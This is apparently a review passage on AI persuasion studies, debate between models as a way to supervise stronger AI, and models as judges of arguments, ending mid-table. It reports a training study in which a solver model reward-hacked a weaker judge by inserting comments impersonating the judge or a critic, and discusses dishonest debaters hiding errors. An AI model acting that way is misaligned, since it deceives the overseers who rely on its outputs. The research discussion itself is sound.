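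Arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the Levers study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). For example, a model could argue for free buses using only true statements and never mention the cost. Checking each claim for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, by Argyle, treats the two studies as evidence of an extensive threat of misinformation. But Stafford thinks they are good news about human reason, because people responded more to evidence than to psychological tricks. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable.

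Stafford is right that giving evidence was the most successful strategy. But the expected loss of trust requires people to find out that a claim was false, and in the experiments with expert persuaders, people hardly ever noticed. They might still learn of errors later from journalists or another chatbot, but this would probably happen slowly and could make them distrust accurate models as well.

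### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A persuader can give more facts and stay accurate when the truth favours their side. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a chatbot, often called DebunkBot, on people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants named the theory and explained why they believed it. The chatbot was given this explanation and a rating of their belief from 0 to 100, and was told to use simple language and the participants' own reasoning to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. In surveys, participants reported weaker belief after the conversation than before it.

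Other researchers have since used similar conversations against climate denial and reluctance to get vaccinated. A 2025 follow-up found that the conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

These experiments show that a model can persuade people toward more accurate beliefs, but not that accuracy is what persuades them. The Levers results suggest that an equally fluent chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory might also persuade people, and a fair test would need one chatbot arguing each side.

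### The objection that the trials are too narrow

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most of these trials reduce persuasion to a short-term change in survey answers, when it should also include lasting changes in belief, in behaviour and in how people look for information.

The complaint about time applies less to the largest studies. Participants in the first Levers experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect a month after talking to GPT-4o, and the voter study found something similar. But these follow-ups only repeated the survey questions. The complaint about behaviour is stronger, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions.

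Wardle and colleagues also read the DebunkBot transcripts to see why some people resisted. Several participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, as they might dismiss a person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." More official statistics are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the chatbot believes whatever officials write, and an average effect doesn't show that such people exist.

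Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have strengthened some of these participants' beliefs. Researchers can't tell from the transcripts whether this happened, because they can't infer from an angry reply what someone would have believed without the conversation. They could check for this by comparing the share of people who became more convinced of the theory after talking to DebunkBot with the share in a control group.

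Their last objection is that researchers can't control the treatment in a trial, because the model's replies differ in every conversation. The averages are still valid, because comparison with a randomly assigned control group measures the average effect of being given that chatbot, however much the conversations vary. But the trial can't identify which part of the conversation caused the effect.

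Without being told to, DebunkBot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised their views, much as counsellors do in motivational interviewing. It also gave factual arguments. In the Levers experiments, telling models to listen first made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did, but those participants were discussing ordinary policies. People defending a conspiracy theory may need to feel heard before facts can persuade them. No trial described here has varied the listening and the facts separately for such people.

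## Whether judges of a debate between models find the right answer

When one model argues and nobody contradicts it, true claims are little more persuasive than false ones. In the conversations described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the two were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident of their own answer. A second debater who knows the subject could point out the first one's errors. If that helps the true side more than the false one, a judge could learn the right answer from two experts without having to trust either.

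To test whether judges find the right answer, researchers usually take a question with a known answer and have one copy of a model defend that answer while another copy defends a wrong one. The judge is a person or a weaker model that knows less than the debaters, often because only the debaters can see the relevant text. The judge reads the debate and picks one of the two answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

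### The original hypothesis

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debates between models as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its central claim was that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, but the paper said only experiments could show where this holds.

An example shows why a debate might lead the judge to the right answer. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge checks. If Alice told the truth from the start,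 Bob never has a false count to point to.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pixels instead of words. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels of an image that the judge couldn't see. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could argue for whichever wrong digit worked best. But the liar could only choose misleading pixels, not fake them, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

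### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline. Experimenters typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by human judges occur because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

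*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success for debates between language models. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
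|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With model judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate when two equally skilled models debated, but less accurate when a single model, the consultant, argued without an opponent.

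The result depended on software that marked every quotation that matched the story. Judges were told to trust only the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

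### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate might help in such experiments only because the debaters supply evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore gave the judge the whole problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which makes the comparison condition a fairer form of consultancy than the usual one.

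If most answers are right, a judge that accepts everything looks accurate. The researchers avoided this problem with a measure called macro-F1. It is the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers:

score for a class = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 score is 140 / (140 + 30) = 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect answers, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41.

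The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 |
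| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The larger Qwen pair has two results because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases without a critic and in 31% with one. The critic lacked an advantage in the same two pairs where the judge often didn't check its claims, so the experiment can't show which factor matters more.

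Where the critic helped, it mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The result therefore supports getting a second opinion more than it supports holding a long debate.

### When a little checking made judges worse

In a small experiment from August 2026, judges did worse when they had a tool for looking up facts, even though such a tool should help them if checking claims does. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three invented worlds three times, for a total of 318 debates. The debaters had descriptions of the worlds, but the judge did not. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. After reading a debate, it could ask a fact-checking model, which also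 had the descriptions, whether particular claims were true.

| Fact checks allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The 70B judge's errors rose from about 6 to 28 when it got one fact check, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no errors, but it judged only 39 debates, and an error rate of 5.3% would produce only about two errors in that many.

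About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began with a misleading fact check. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which counted against the honest debater. A better fact-checker could prevent this kind of mistake.

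Most of the smaller judge's new errors had a different cause. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then wrongly concluded that this debater had the better case overall. Judges in Elasky's experiment could work through the entire problem, which is much more useful than confirming an isolated fact.

The 98% accuracy without any fact checks is surprisingly high for a judge that had no information about these worlds. Perhaps the honest debaters argued much better, or perhaps the wrong answers sounded wrong even before the debate. Testing the judge on the questions and answers alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

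### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after, while in consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

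The first rise is probably real, but the percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its judges could have improved somewhat just by becoming less sure of their mistakes.

Results for model judges were mixed. When they were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

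In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can mislead human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, a model had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, fallacies or extra words, or to keep returning to the first information the judge had read. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

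However, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the tricks. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect, since people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%).

### Arguing against one's own view

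A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it is right, in which case it isn't lying and may argue just as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what models believed before they debated. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash moral and other subjective questions, five times each, and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145.

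In debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence.

These results are compatible, because a good argument for an unpopular conclusion can still lose. Suppose a dilemma pits keeping a promise against obeying the law. The models consistently put the law first, so a model defending the promise may have to offer more reasons and examples. GPT-5 could give it credit for these even if Haiku sided with the law.

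Haiku's opinions probably decided many of the debates. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. If Haiku and the debaters tend to share opinions, models will win more often when they defend the side they agree with, even if they argue no better for it. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems.

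The experiment only weakly supports the idea that lies are harder to defend. Its questions had no known answers, and the models didn't always defend their own beliefs. When told that the judge was the kind of person who would disagree with them, they often chose to defend the judge's likely view instead.

### The order of speakers

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the models took turns. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word. Haiku favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Researchers can avoid this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time, then showing the judge the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

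Liu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite bias in people. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

### What happens when models train to win

Training could make debaters better at finding errors or better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training.

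When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). But in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit critique length. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solver was wrong, and by the end of training it rarely conceded.

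### When winning is evidence of being right

A win is evidence for an answer only if the same debater would have been less likely to win arguing the opposite answer. This is easiest to show when copies of one model debate each other, because neither side is more skilled. In Carro's experiment, every model argued both sides, yet o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, which means many of its wins reflected skill.

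The rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess shows how skill can cancel out the truth's advantage:

chance that the right side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − T) / 400))

With equally skilled debaters, Khan and colleagues' model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point rating advantage for having the right answer. If that advantage stayed fixed, accuracy would fall to 50% when the debater with the wrong answer was 200 points more skilled, and to 36% at 300 points. However, Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grows as both debaters become more persuasive.

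The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. In the prime number example, Bob might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the mistake.

To find the right answer, the judge has to be able to settle the point that decides the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant, where a compelling lie may beat the right answer. Anyone can check a proposed solution by putting the numbers into the equations, but a judge who hasn't eaten at either restaurant has to rely on what the debaters say. Most political debates are more like choosing a restaurant. They seldom offer a decisive check, and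 the judges usually have their own opinions, so a model's win is little evidence that its side is right.

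## Whether models understand the arguments in a debate

A debater can win without following what its opponent said, and a judge can pick the right side for a bad reason. De Wynter and Yuan therefore measured persuasion and comprehension on the same debates. They concluded that models persuade people well but don't understand the dialogue. The persuasion result comes from a small number of people, and the comprehension result rests on the assumption that a model that disagrees with human annotators has failed to understand something.

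### The 51 debates

The researchers collected 51 debates with 984 messages, or just under ten turns per debate.

| One side | Other side | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Person | ChatGPT, without debate rules | 10 |
| Person | GPT-4 Turbo, with the DE rules | 28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the DE rules | GPT-4, with the DE rules | 13 |

None of the people were professional debaters. They knew their opponent was a model, and the researchers had warned them it could sound very persuasive. Their topics ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis.

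The researchers wrote the DE rules into GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. Before each message, the model made brief notes on four things:

- what position the opponent held
- what strategy the opponent was using
- its own position, which had to be the opposite one
- its own strategy.

The model chose strategies from a fixed list. Besides the questions, challenges and resolution demands described earlier, it could change the focus, continue with its earlier point or concede. Resolution demands were for contradictions, so if someone said that free buses would cost too much and later that the city had money to spare, the model was supposed to ask which statement they stood by. The notes became part of the history it received on the next turn, which gave it a rough record of positions, though not a full commitment store.

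In early tests, the model sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made. The researchers limited the number of questions and required the model to write "I concede" if it ran out of arguments or couldn't refute its opponent.

ChatGPT at first refused to debate, so the researchers opened with a message describing it as a debater bot that was helping the user get better at debate. The two set-ups therefore differed in the models' roles as well as the rules. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to change the user's mind, while ChatGPT had been asked to be a practice partner.

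### What the participants reported

| Participants' answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the debate (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Effectiveness of the AI at debating (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Persuasive skill of the AI (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Changed their position | 3% | 11% |

There is no good evidence here that the DE rules made the model more persuasive, although people seem to have liked debating it more. The rules' large advantage in the last row depends on a figure of 3%, which can't be a share of ten debates. If one of the ten people had changed their mind, the figure would be 10%, almost the same as in the other group. If none had, the difference between three out of 28 and none out of ten could still easily be chance.

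Ten of the 28 people who faced the DE rules conceded, compared with one of the ten who faced ChatGPT. Only about three of the 28 said they had changed their minds, so most of those who conceded apparently kept their opinions, as Ben might have done in the debate about buses.

The 2025 version of the paper gives two conflicting sets of win rates, so neither can be relied on. People won more often against GPT-4 Turbo with the rules than against ChatGPT in one set, and less often in the other.

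Several participants found that the follow-up questions made them examine why they held their view. Others felt that the model was bullying them or trying to make them contradict themselves, and three said that it lied. Two complained that it replied too fast for them to keep up.

### Telling listeners that a debater is an AI

Models write fluently, so a reader may mistake good prose for a good argument. To reduce this effect, de Wynter and Yuan used two similar male voices for the audio versions of the debates. They divided the fifteen listeners into three groups.

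| What the listeners knew | Share of reports in which a listener's position had changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 62.0% |
| One or both speakers were AI | 34.1% |
| Which speakers were AI | 34.9% |

The difference is large, but each group had only five people, so two unusual listeners could produce nearly all of it, however many debates they heard. For example, if three listeners in the first group changed their position after 34% of debates, like the listeners in the other groups, and the other two changed theirs after every debate, the group's average would be (3 × 34 + 2 × 100) / 5 ≈ 60%.

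The survey also asked only whether a listener's position had changed completely, slightly or not at all, so it did not distinguish listeners persuaded by the model from those persuaded by the human debater. Listeners separately rated their agreement with the topic before and after the debate. The ratings of those who knew nothing about AI changed slightly in almost all debates, while those of the other two groups mostly stayed the same.

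The comments do suggest that listeners were more critical when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. Uninformed listeners often described the model as better prepared or more scientific. Some of those who had been warned complained that it repeated itself or sounded like a politician. (Not every verdict was about the quality of the arguments. One listener declared that both debaters had lost because they called weed "weeds".)

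Results from other experiments are mixed. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. Researchers interviewed in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* suggest that people may process opposing views less defensively when they think the views come from an AI. But a chatbot was less persuasive when a notice revealed its persuasive purpose and instructions. Perhaps people object more to an AI trying to persuade them than to AI itself. The effect of a label probably also depends on whether someone is arguing or only listening, but fifteen listeners are too few to confirm this.

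### How the comprehension test worked

In the comprehension test, the five annotators didn't know that some of the debaters were models. They picked out every argument, including those that left a reason unstated, and marked each one on seven criteria (C-0 to C-6). For C-7, they named the winner of the whole debate. The researchers combined the annotators' marks by majority vote.

Four models then did the same job: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Phi-3.5 MoE from Microsoft, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They received the annotators' rubric, with examples from other debates. For each message, a model read the debate up to that point, then extracted the message's arguments and marked them. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with a second set of instructions, which an automatic procedure had improved by correcting the model's mistakes on one transcript.

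The simplest way to compare a model with the annotators is to count how often they give the same mark. This can be misleading when one mark is much more common than the others. Suppose the annotators decide that 90 of 100 arguments have supporting reasons. A model that always answers "has reasons" would agree with them 90% of the time, even without reading the arguments.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

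kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, multiply how often each side uses a mark, then add up the products for all the marks. The annotators say "has reasons" 90% of the time and the model says it 100% of the time. They say "no reasons" 10% and 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and

kappa = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

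Suppose a second model correctly labels five of the ten arguments that lack reasons, but wrongly labels five of the other 90 as lacking them. It also agrees with the annotators on 90 of the 100 arguments. Both the model and the annotators use the label "has reasons" 90% of the time, so their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the model's kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The kappa shows that the second model can partly tell the two kinds of argument apart, which the raw agreement doesn't show.

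De Wynter and Yuan used weighted kappa, which also accounts for how far apart two marks are. On a scale from 0 to 2, a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts more than one between 1 and 2. A model that always gives the same mark still scores 0, and perfect agreement still scores 1.

### How the models did

The table shows the highest agreement any model reached on each criterion. GPT-4o reached it in every case, with one of its two sets of instructions.

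| Criterion | Question | Marks | Highest weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-0 | Are there reasons for the thesis? | 0 to 2 | 0.30 |
| C-1 | Are the reasons consistent with each other and with the thesis? | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| C-2 | Are the reasons relevant? | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| C-3 | Do the reasons make the conclusion more likely? | 0 to 2 | 0.37 |
| C-4 | How convincing is the argument? | 0 to 2 | 0.49 |
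| C-5 | Has the speaker dealt with the counterarguments? | 0 to 2 | 0.34 |
| C-6 | How many points does the argument deserve? | −2 to 2 | 0.48 |
| C-7 | Who won the debate? | Player 1, Player 2 or draw | 0.49 |

GPT-4o did best, but no model averaged more than about 0.3 across the criteria, and Phi-3.5 scored 0 on three of them. The annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86 on C-0 to C-6, far above any of the models' results.

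The lowest figure is for C-0, which is odd because it looks like the easiest question. The annotators usually found that a thesis had reasons, while all four models tended to mark it as having none. O3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also often marked a message as containing no argument at all. Some of this may be a disagreement about definitions. In "free buses would take cars off the road, so the air would be cleaner", the claim about cars is a reason for the claim about air, but a strict reader could call it an unsupported thesis.

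Formatting errors may also explain some of the low scores. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 often ignored the required format, and the published charts group unreadable answers with verdicts that there was no argument. A model that understood an argument but wrote its mark in the wrong place would therefore lose points.

GPT-4o must have recognised at least some of the inconsistent and irrelevant reasons, because it got a kappa of 0.61, and a model that gives only the most common mark gets a kappa of 0. De Wynter and Yuan attribute the better scores to the models' tendency to give the most common mark, but that can explain only a high raw agreement, such as GPT-4o's 81% on consistency.

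Models also judge too leniently in other tests, but this can depend on the instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models judged whether research proposals were sound. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals and still accepted 74.4% of the sound ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart that didn't show under the standard instructions.

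### Points and winners

A judge who gives one side more points for its arguments would normally name that side the winner. The annotators did so 73% of the time and the models 55% of the time on average. Phi-3.5 (71%) and GPT-4o with the improved instructions (67%) came close to the annotators, while o3-mini (37%) and DeepSeek-R1 (35%) were far below them.

De Wynter and Yuan take this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. It may be, but the point total is a crude measure of who won. A debater who makes eight fair arguments gets more points than one who makes three very good ones, and one unanswered objection can decide a debate. The annotators themselves departed from the total in about a quarter of their verdicts.

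The models also seldom declared a draw. The annotators did so in 24% of the debates, o3-mini in 4% and GPT-4o in 2%, while the other two models never did. On average the models chose Player 2 in 62% of debates, while the annotators chose the two players about equally often. Player 2 was always a model, so the models may have preferred text written by models, as the evaluators in Kim and colleagues' essay comparison did. They may also have preferred whichever player came second. Swapping the labels and the order would help separate these explanations.

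### Does poor marking show poor comprehension?

De Wynter and Yuan used different models to debate and to mark the debates, so that no model would mark its own work. Their study therefore didn't test whether GPT-4 Turbo, which did the persuading, could recognise a relevant reason or an unanswered objection, and Phi-3.5's poor marks are weak evidence that it couldn't. Persuading and judging may also be separate abilities. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compared how well models solve problems, persuade others and guard against bad advice, recommends monitoring all three separately.

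Even when the same model does both, marking an argument is a different task from answering one. Many people can reply sensibly to an objection but would struggle to apply a rubric with eight criteria. The annotators' marks for GPT-4 Turbo's messages are better evidence of how it handled the debate. In debates against people, they marked 51% of the model's arguments as good, compared with 31% of its opponents'. That doesn't prove comprehension either, but a model that had lost track of the discussion would probably not have done so well.

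Human annotators also agree much more on some criteria than on others. Their agreement with one another about who won averaged only 0.41, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.49. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with an individual, because a majority vote evens out individual differences. Still, when people agree so little about who won, a model's different answer isn't a sign that it failed to understand. The debates that Robinson and colleagues ran avoid this problem by using formal rules, under which the recorded moves decide the winner.

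On the arguments themselves, the gap between 0.86 and the models' scores is too large to dismiss. But the annotators had an advantage over the models, which got only the finished rubric and a few examples. The annotators had done a trial round, and the researchers had revised the rubric in response to their questions, so some of their close agreement may come from a shared understanding of how to apply it.

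The results on the winner are imprecise because they come from only 51 verdicts. The results on arguments come from nearly a thousand messages, so they are less likely to be due to chance. But the models that debated or judged date from 2023 to early 2025, and all are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

The test also did not measure how much the models knew about the topics participants debated, such as patents, Brexit and climate change. A model might know a great deal about patents but be poor at labelling premises, or the reverse.

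The test shows that four older models, with these instructions, couldn't mark arguments the way trained annotators do. This is a good reason not to rely on such models to judge debates, but much weaker evidence that models in general don't understand arguments. The abstract of the version that de Wynter and Yuan published in July 2026 is somewhat more careful than the 2025 text. They describe the models as unable to show comprehension, and they now ask whether a debater needs to know what it is talking about, where they had earlier claimed that it doesn't.

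Researchers could test understanding more directly by making small changes to a transcript, such as deleting the reply to an objection or replacing a relevant reason with an irrelevant one that sounds similar. They could then ask the debating model which objections are still open. The change itself would determine the right answer, so the test wouldn't depend on annotators' opinions.

Shen and colleagues' *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) presents LoFa, a test of how well models resist fallacious arguments. Its score is designed to separate failing to resist a fallacy from not knowing the answer. Resistance varied with the type of fallacy, and different models had different weaknesses. Understanding arguments may therefore take several skills, and a model may have only some of them.

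### Rating opening speeches

Larger studies of models as judges give a more favourable picture, at least for single speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, from the research behind IBM's Project Debater. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written and some with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening it was, and the researchers asked 23 models to rate the same speeches.

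To compare the models with individual people, the researchers took pairs of human raters who had marked many of the same speeches, replaced one rater in each pair with a model, and measured the agreement again. Some models agreed with the remaining rater about as well as the person they replaced, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters generally did badly. Among the Qwen models, the correlation between the model's and the people's average scores for each source of speeches was between −0.25 and 0.13 for the three smallest and between 0.70 and 0.91 for the four largest.

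The larger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to the speeches from automatic systems. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as the raters did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the raters did. Sternlicht and colleagues correctly treat this as a difference from human behaviour, but the model may have judged the GPT-2 speeches better than the raters did. GPT-2 often wrote fluent text that made little sense, and a reader who followed the argument closely might well give it a 1 or a 2.

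This study also shows a weakness of kappa. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the 70B version, although the larger model's ranking of the speeches was closer to people's. Kappa is lower when a judge uses the scale differently from people, even if the judge puts everything in the right order. Some of the low figures in de Wynter and Yuan's test could have the same cause, since their models also gave marks in different proportions from the annotators.

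Five of the best judge models also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them higher than the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, and the human speeches were transcripts of people talking, so the result may reflect a bias toward neat paragraphs and clear structure.

An opening speech has no opponent to answer, so a model can judge it well without being able to tell whether a later speaker has dealt with an objection. That was one of the criteria on which GPT-4o did worst.

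### Judging whole debates

*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on complete debates from competitions such as the World Universities Debating Championship. Each of the 32 debates had four teams and eight speeches of about seven minutes. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku received the transcript and the official judging manual, then ranked the teams and scored the speeches. The researchers compared these rankings and scores with the official judges'.

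All three models put each team about one place away from its official position, on average. That sounds close, but with only four teams a random ranking isn't far off either. For n teams, its average error is

(n² − 1) / (3n) = (16 − 1) / 12 = 1.25 places.

So the models did only a little better than guessing.

The models did worse at predicting scores, coming within 5 points of the official score about 70% of the time. Judges can give a speech anything from 50 to 100, but at this level they use a narrow range, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing 80 for every speech would come within 5 points about 94% of the time.

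Some of these errors are probably calibration errors, since a model that ranks speeches correctly but scores them all 6 points too low would fail completely by this measure. The poor team rankings are harder to explain this way. The models had to read about 32,000 tokens of debate and keep track of how eight speakers had answered one another, and the judging manual added another 18,000 tokens. Current models handle long texts much better, so the results may be out of date. It also isn't clear how well a second panel of expert judges would have agreed with the official one. Without that figure, it's impossible to tell how much of the error comes from the models rather than from disagreement between judges.

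### Predicting whose mind will change

Judging an argument can also mean predicting whether it will persuade someone. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to examine this in language models. A newer study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), includes GPT-5.5 and uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a delta symbol to replies that change their minds.

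The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models were given the replies one at a time, played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed the poster's view. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, it is easy to convert these figures:

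accuracy = (1 + kappa) / 2 = (1 + 0.178) / 2 = 59%.

Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many replies, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had worked. Yet the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so they seem to share some idea of what a persuasive reply looks like.

The researchers looked for that shared idea by measuring which features of a post or reply were associated with success. The table shows the change in the odds that a reply persuades, and each row uses the same measure for people and models.

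| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | +46% | +36% |
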